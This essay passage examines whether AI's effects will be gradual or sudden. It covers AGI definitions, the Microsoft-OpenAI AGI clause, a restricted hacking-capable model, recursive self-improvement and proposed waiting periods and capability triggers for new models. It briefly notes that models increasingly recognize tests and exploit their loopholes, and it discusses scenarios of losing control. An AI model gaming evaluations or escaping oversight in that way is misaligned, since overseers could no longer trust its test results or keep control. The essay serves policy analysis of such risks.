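Kapoor and Narayanan allow one large exception, recursive self-improvement. They accept that they could be wrong about it, and that it might speed up AI research without limit and cause "some discontinuities in impact", even if most of the economy adopted the results slowly. They therefore want early warning systems for it. An announcement of AGI could not serve as the warning, because it could come long before or long after recursive self-improvement.

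### Fast models and slow institutions

Eighteen months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization to study both the technology and the obstacles to its use. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they still expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI transforms society.

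Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Optimists predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the obstacle but ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in simulation. The length of the delay therefore depends partly on policy. If governments and companies work hard to remove the obstacles, the decades that electricity took are a weak guide to how long AI will take.

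They also report a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This agrees with Epoch AI's experiment, in which two models failed to match a human invention. But a pass-or-fail score such as acceptance by reviewers can hide gradual improvement. Having reviewers comment on each part of the work, with every new generation of models, would give earlier warning of that improvement.

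### Would anyone recognize the milestone?

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone will know when AGI has arrived, because every kind of definition has a serious flaw. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This describes the state of the world as well as the system, so nobody could confirm it until AI had spread through the economy. Other definitions require real understanding of cause and effect, which is hard to observe inside a network. Definitions based on test scores are easy to check, but developers can train a model to do well on the tests without making it useful elsewhere.

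When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a small improvement. The disagreement has continued with stronger models. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI. They argued that general intelligence can't require perfection or expertise in every field, because no person has either. But GPT-5 had fallen far short of AGI on Khoja and Hiscott's scale a few months earlier.

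The San Diego scholars have a reasonable case if AGI requires only median human ability. If they are right, the world passed the AGI milestone on a date nobody can name, and daily life went on much as before. That would support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AGI is hard to recognize. It would be weaker evidence that the effects of AI will always be slow, because the models of early 2026 still lacked abilities, such as continual learning, that might be needed for larger effects.

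Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial reason to settle whether AGI had arrived. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced that October, it had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and OpenAI would pay it a share of revenue until an independent panel of experts verified that AGI existed. The companies changed the agreement in April 2026, and news outlets reported that the AGI clause was gone. Microsoft's announcement of the change does not mention AGI, but the terms it lists no longer depend on it. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032.

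Microsoft gives certainty and predictability as reasons for the change. OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through other cloud companies, so doubts about the definition may not have been the main motive. Even so, two companies with a lot of money at stake replaced a milestone with calendar dates.

A transfer milestone would be easier to verify than AGI. An examiner can invent a physical world, keep its rules secret and compare a pretrained model with one trained from scratch. A good result would show that the model had transferred its learning across a particular gap, but not how much the economy would change. The laboratory might also be the only one to know at first, since it can run such a test months before releasing the model.

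### Abilities that matter before they spread

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, attributes their view's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which the writer admits to sharing. A better reason to doubt the view is that software spreads much faster than machinery. A factory owner had to buy motors and perhaps a new building, but an AI company can give all its customers a better model overnight.

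Adoption is especially fast inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in June 2026 the company's engineers were producing on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that obstacles remain even where AI adoption is almost complete. Still, a near doubling of speed is already large, and it has occurred in the one field where Kapoor and Narayanan allow for sudden effects.

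Hacking with AI can do harm even if hardly anyone has adopted the technology. An attacker needs only one copy of a capable model to find and use a flaw in software that runs on a million computers. Defenders have to install the repair on every one of them, so slow adoption of the repair makes the effects worse. If they repair 95% of the computers within a month, 50,000 are still open to attack.

Claude Mythos Preview is a real test of such an ability. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to selected organizations because of what it described as a leap in the model's hacking ability. Those organizations used it to secure their software. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model had scrambled cybersecurity around the world. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit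 flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much the model helped find flaws in practice.

The jump therefore immediately affected Anthropic's release plans and the organizations with access, long before the public could use the model. But it was narrow, and it put the best models only seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which would have reached the same level around November 2026. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

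The restriction also shows the value and the limits of separating capability from power. Anthropic reduced the model's power by deciding who could use it, but this works only while few developers have the same capability. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to spread quickly between countries, so they doubt that a lead of a few months could decide the rivalry between the United States and China. They think wide adoption matters more. However, their essay leaves out military AI, and a seven-month lead in breaking into computers might be most valuable to an army or an intelligence service.

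An ability can have effects before any outsider gets access to the model. In late November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

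### A waiting period for new models

If some abilities matter immediately, governments and companies may want to decide in advance what to do when a model acquires one. In June 2026, Anthropic asked AI laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to address this concern. He opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

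Amodei treats self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, AI writes code that filters training data, which laboratories have done for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human understanding the process. He would limit self-improvement with a waiting period. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

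Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of only 14 days. If a laboratory finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of this research for 12% of the time before its successor is ready, and a 90-day wait keeps it out for 75%. The laboratory can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the rule limits how fast improvements build on one another without stopping research.

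The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer one without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that control would be lost after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days, and the legal proposal would delay it by 12 to 18 months. These figures leave out the value of what people might learn about a model before it helps to design the next. But if a laboratory finds a serious problem on day 13, a fixed wait is useful only if someone can extend it.

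David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen report that he thinks big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. The objection applies better to the plan's audits and risk assessments than to its waiting period. The waiting period would mainly burden the leading laboratories, because a company that adapts an existing model for insurance claims, for example, isn't advancing the frontier and wouldn't have to wait.

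Much depends on how the law defines the frontier. If it used a fixed test score, cheaper computing would bring more small companies above that score every year, as Sacks fears. If it compared each model with the best existing ones, small companies would stay exempt, but so would dangerous models whose abilities had become common. Safety advocates worry about small models because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

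In September, Dave Karpf raised a different objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has reasons to set the threshold just above its own latest model. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House later in September, but by early December there were still no new laws.

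### What makes a trigger usable

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes a broader rule. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, and thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

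Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is a poor basis for a transfer threshold, even though it is precise and hard to dispute. The orbit transformer predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity, and a particular skill can appear abruptly while the average prediction error falls smoothly. A transfer threshold needs a test in an unfamiliar domain, just as a hacking threshold needs a test of hacking.

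The test must also come early, because a trigger that depends on harm in the outside world is too late for a model that can help build its successor as soon as its training ends. Outside examiners therefore need access to unreleased models. They also need fresh, secret tasks, because models increasingly recognize tests and exploit their loopholes. The examiners should repeat the test with different software around the model, since that software can raise its score as much as a new model would.

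Someone has to set the threshold, choose the examiners and decide on the response before the result is known. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier OpenAI proposal for leaving these parts vague, including how to measure capabilities, how to define the thresholds and who would do the assessing. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would need the same details before a court could enforce it. The old agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had a panel of experts and clear consequences, but it relied on a term whose meaning experts still dispute.

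The response should also depend on how accurate the test is. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models have really crossed a threshold, and that a test detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For every 100 models, it would give about 4.5 correct alarms and 4.75 false ones. Since about half of the alarms would be false, a 60-day wait after each one might be acceptable, but a permanent ban would not. An agency could use the wait to run slower, more accurate tests, then either release the model for research or extend the restriction.

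For transfer, a usable trigger might be a model that repeatedly learns the rules of several secret physical worlds with no more practice than a trained person needs. The first response could be a waiting period in which examiners test the same model on hacking, AI research and laboratory work, so that they know which abilities have improved along with its grasp of physics before it helps train another model.
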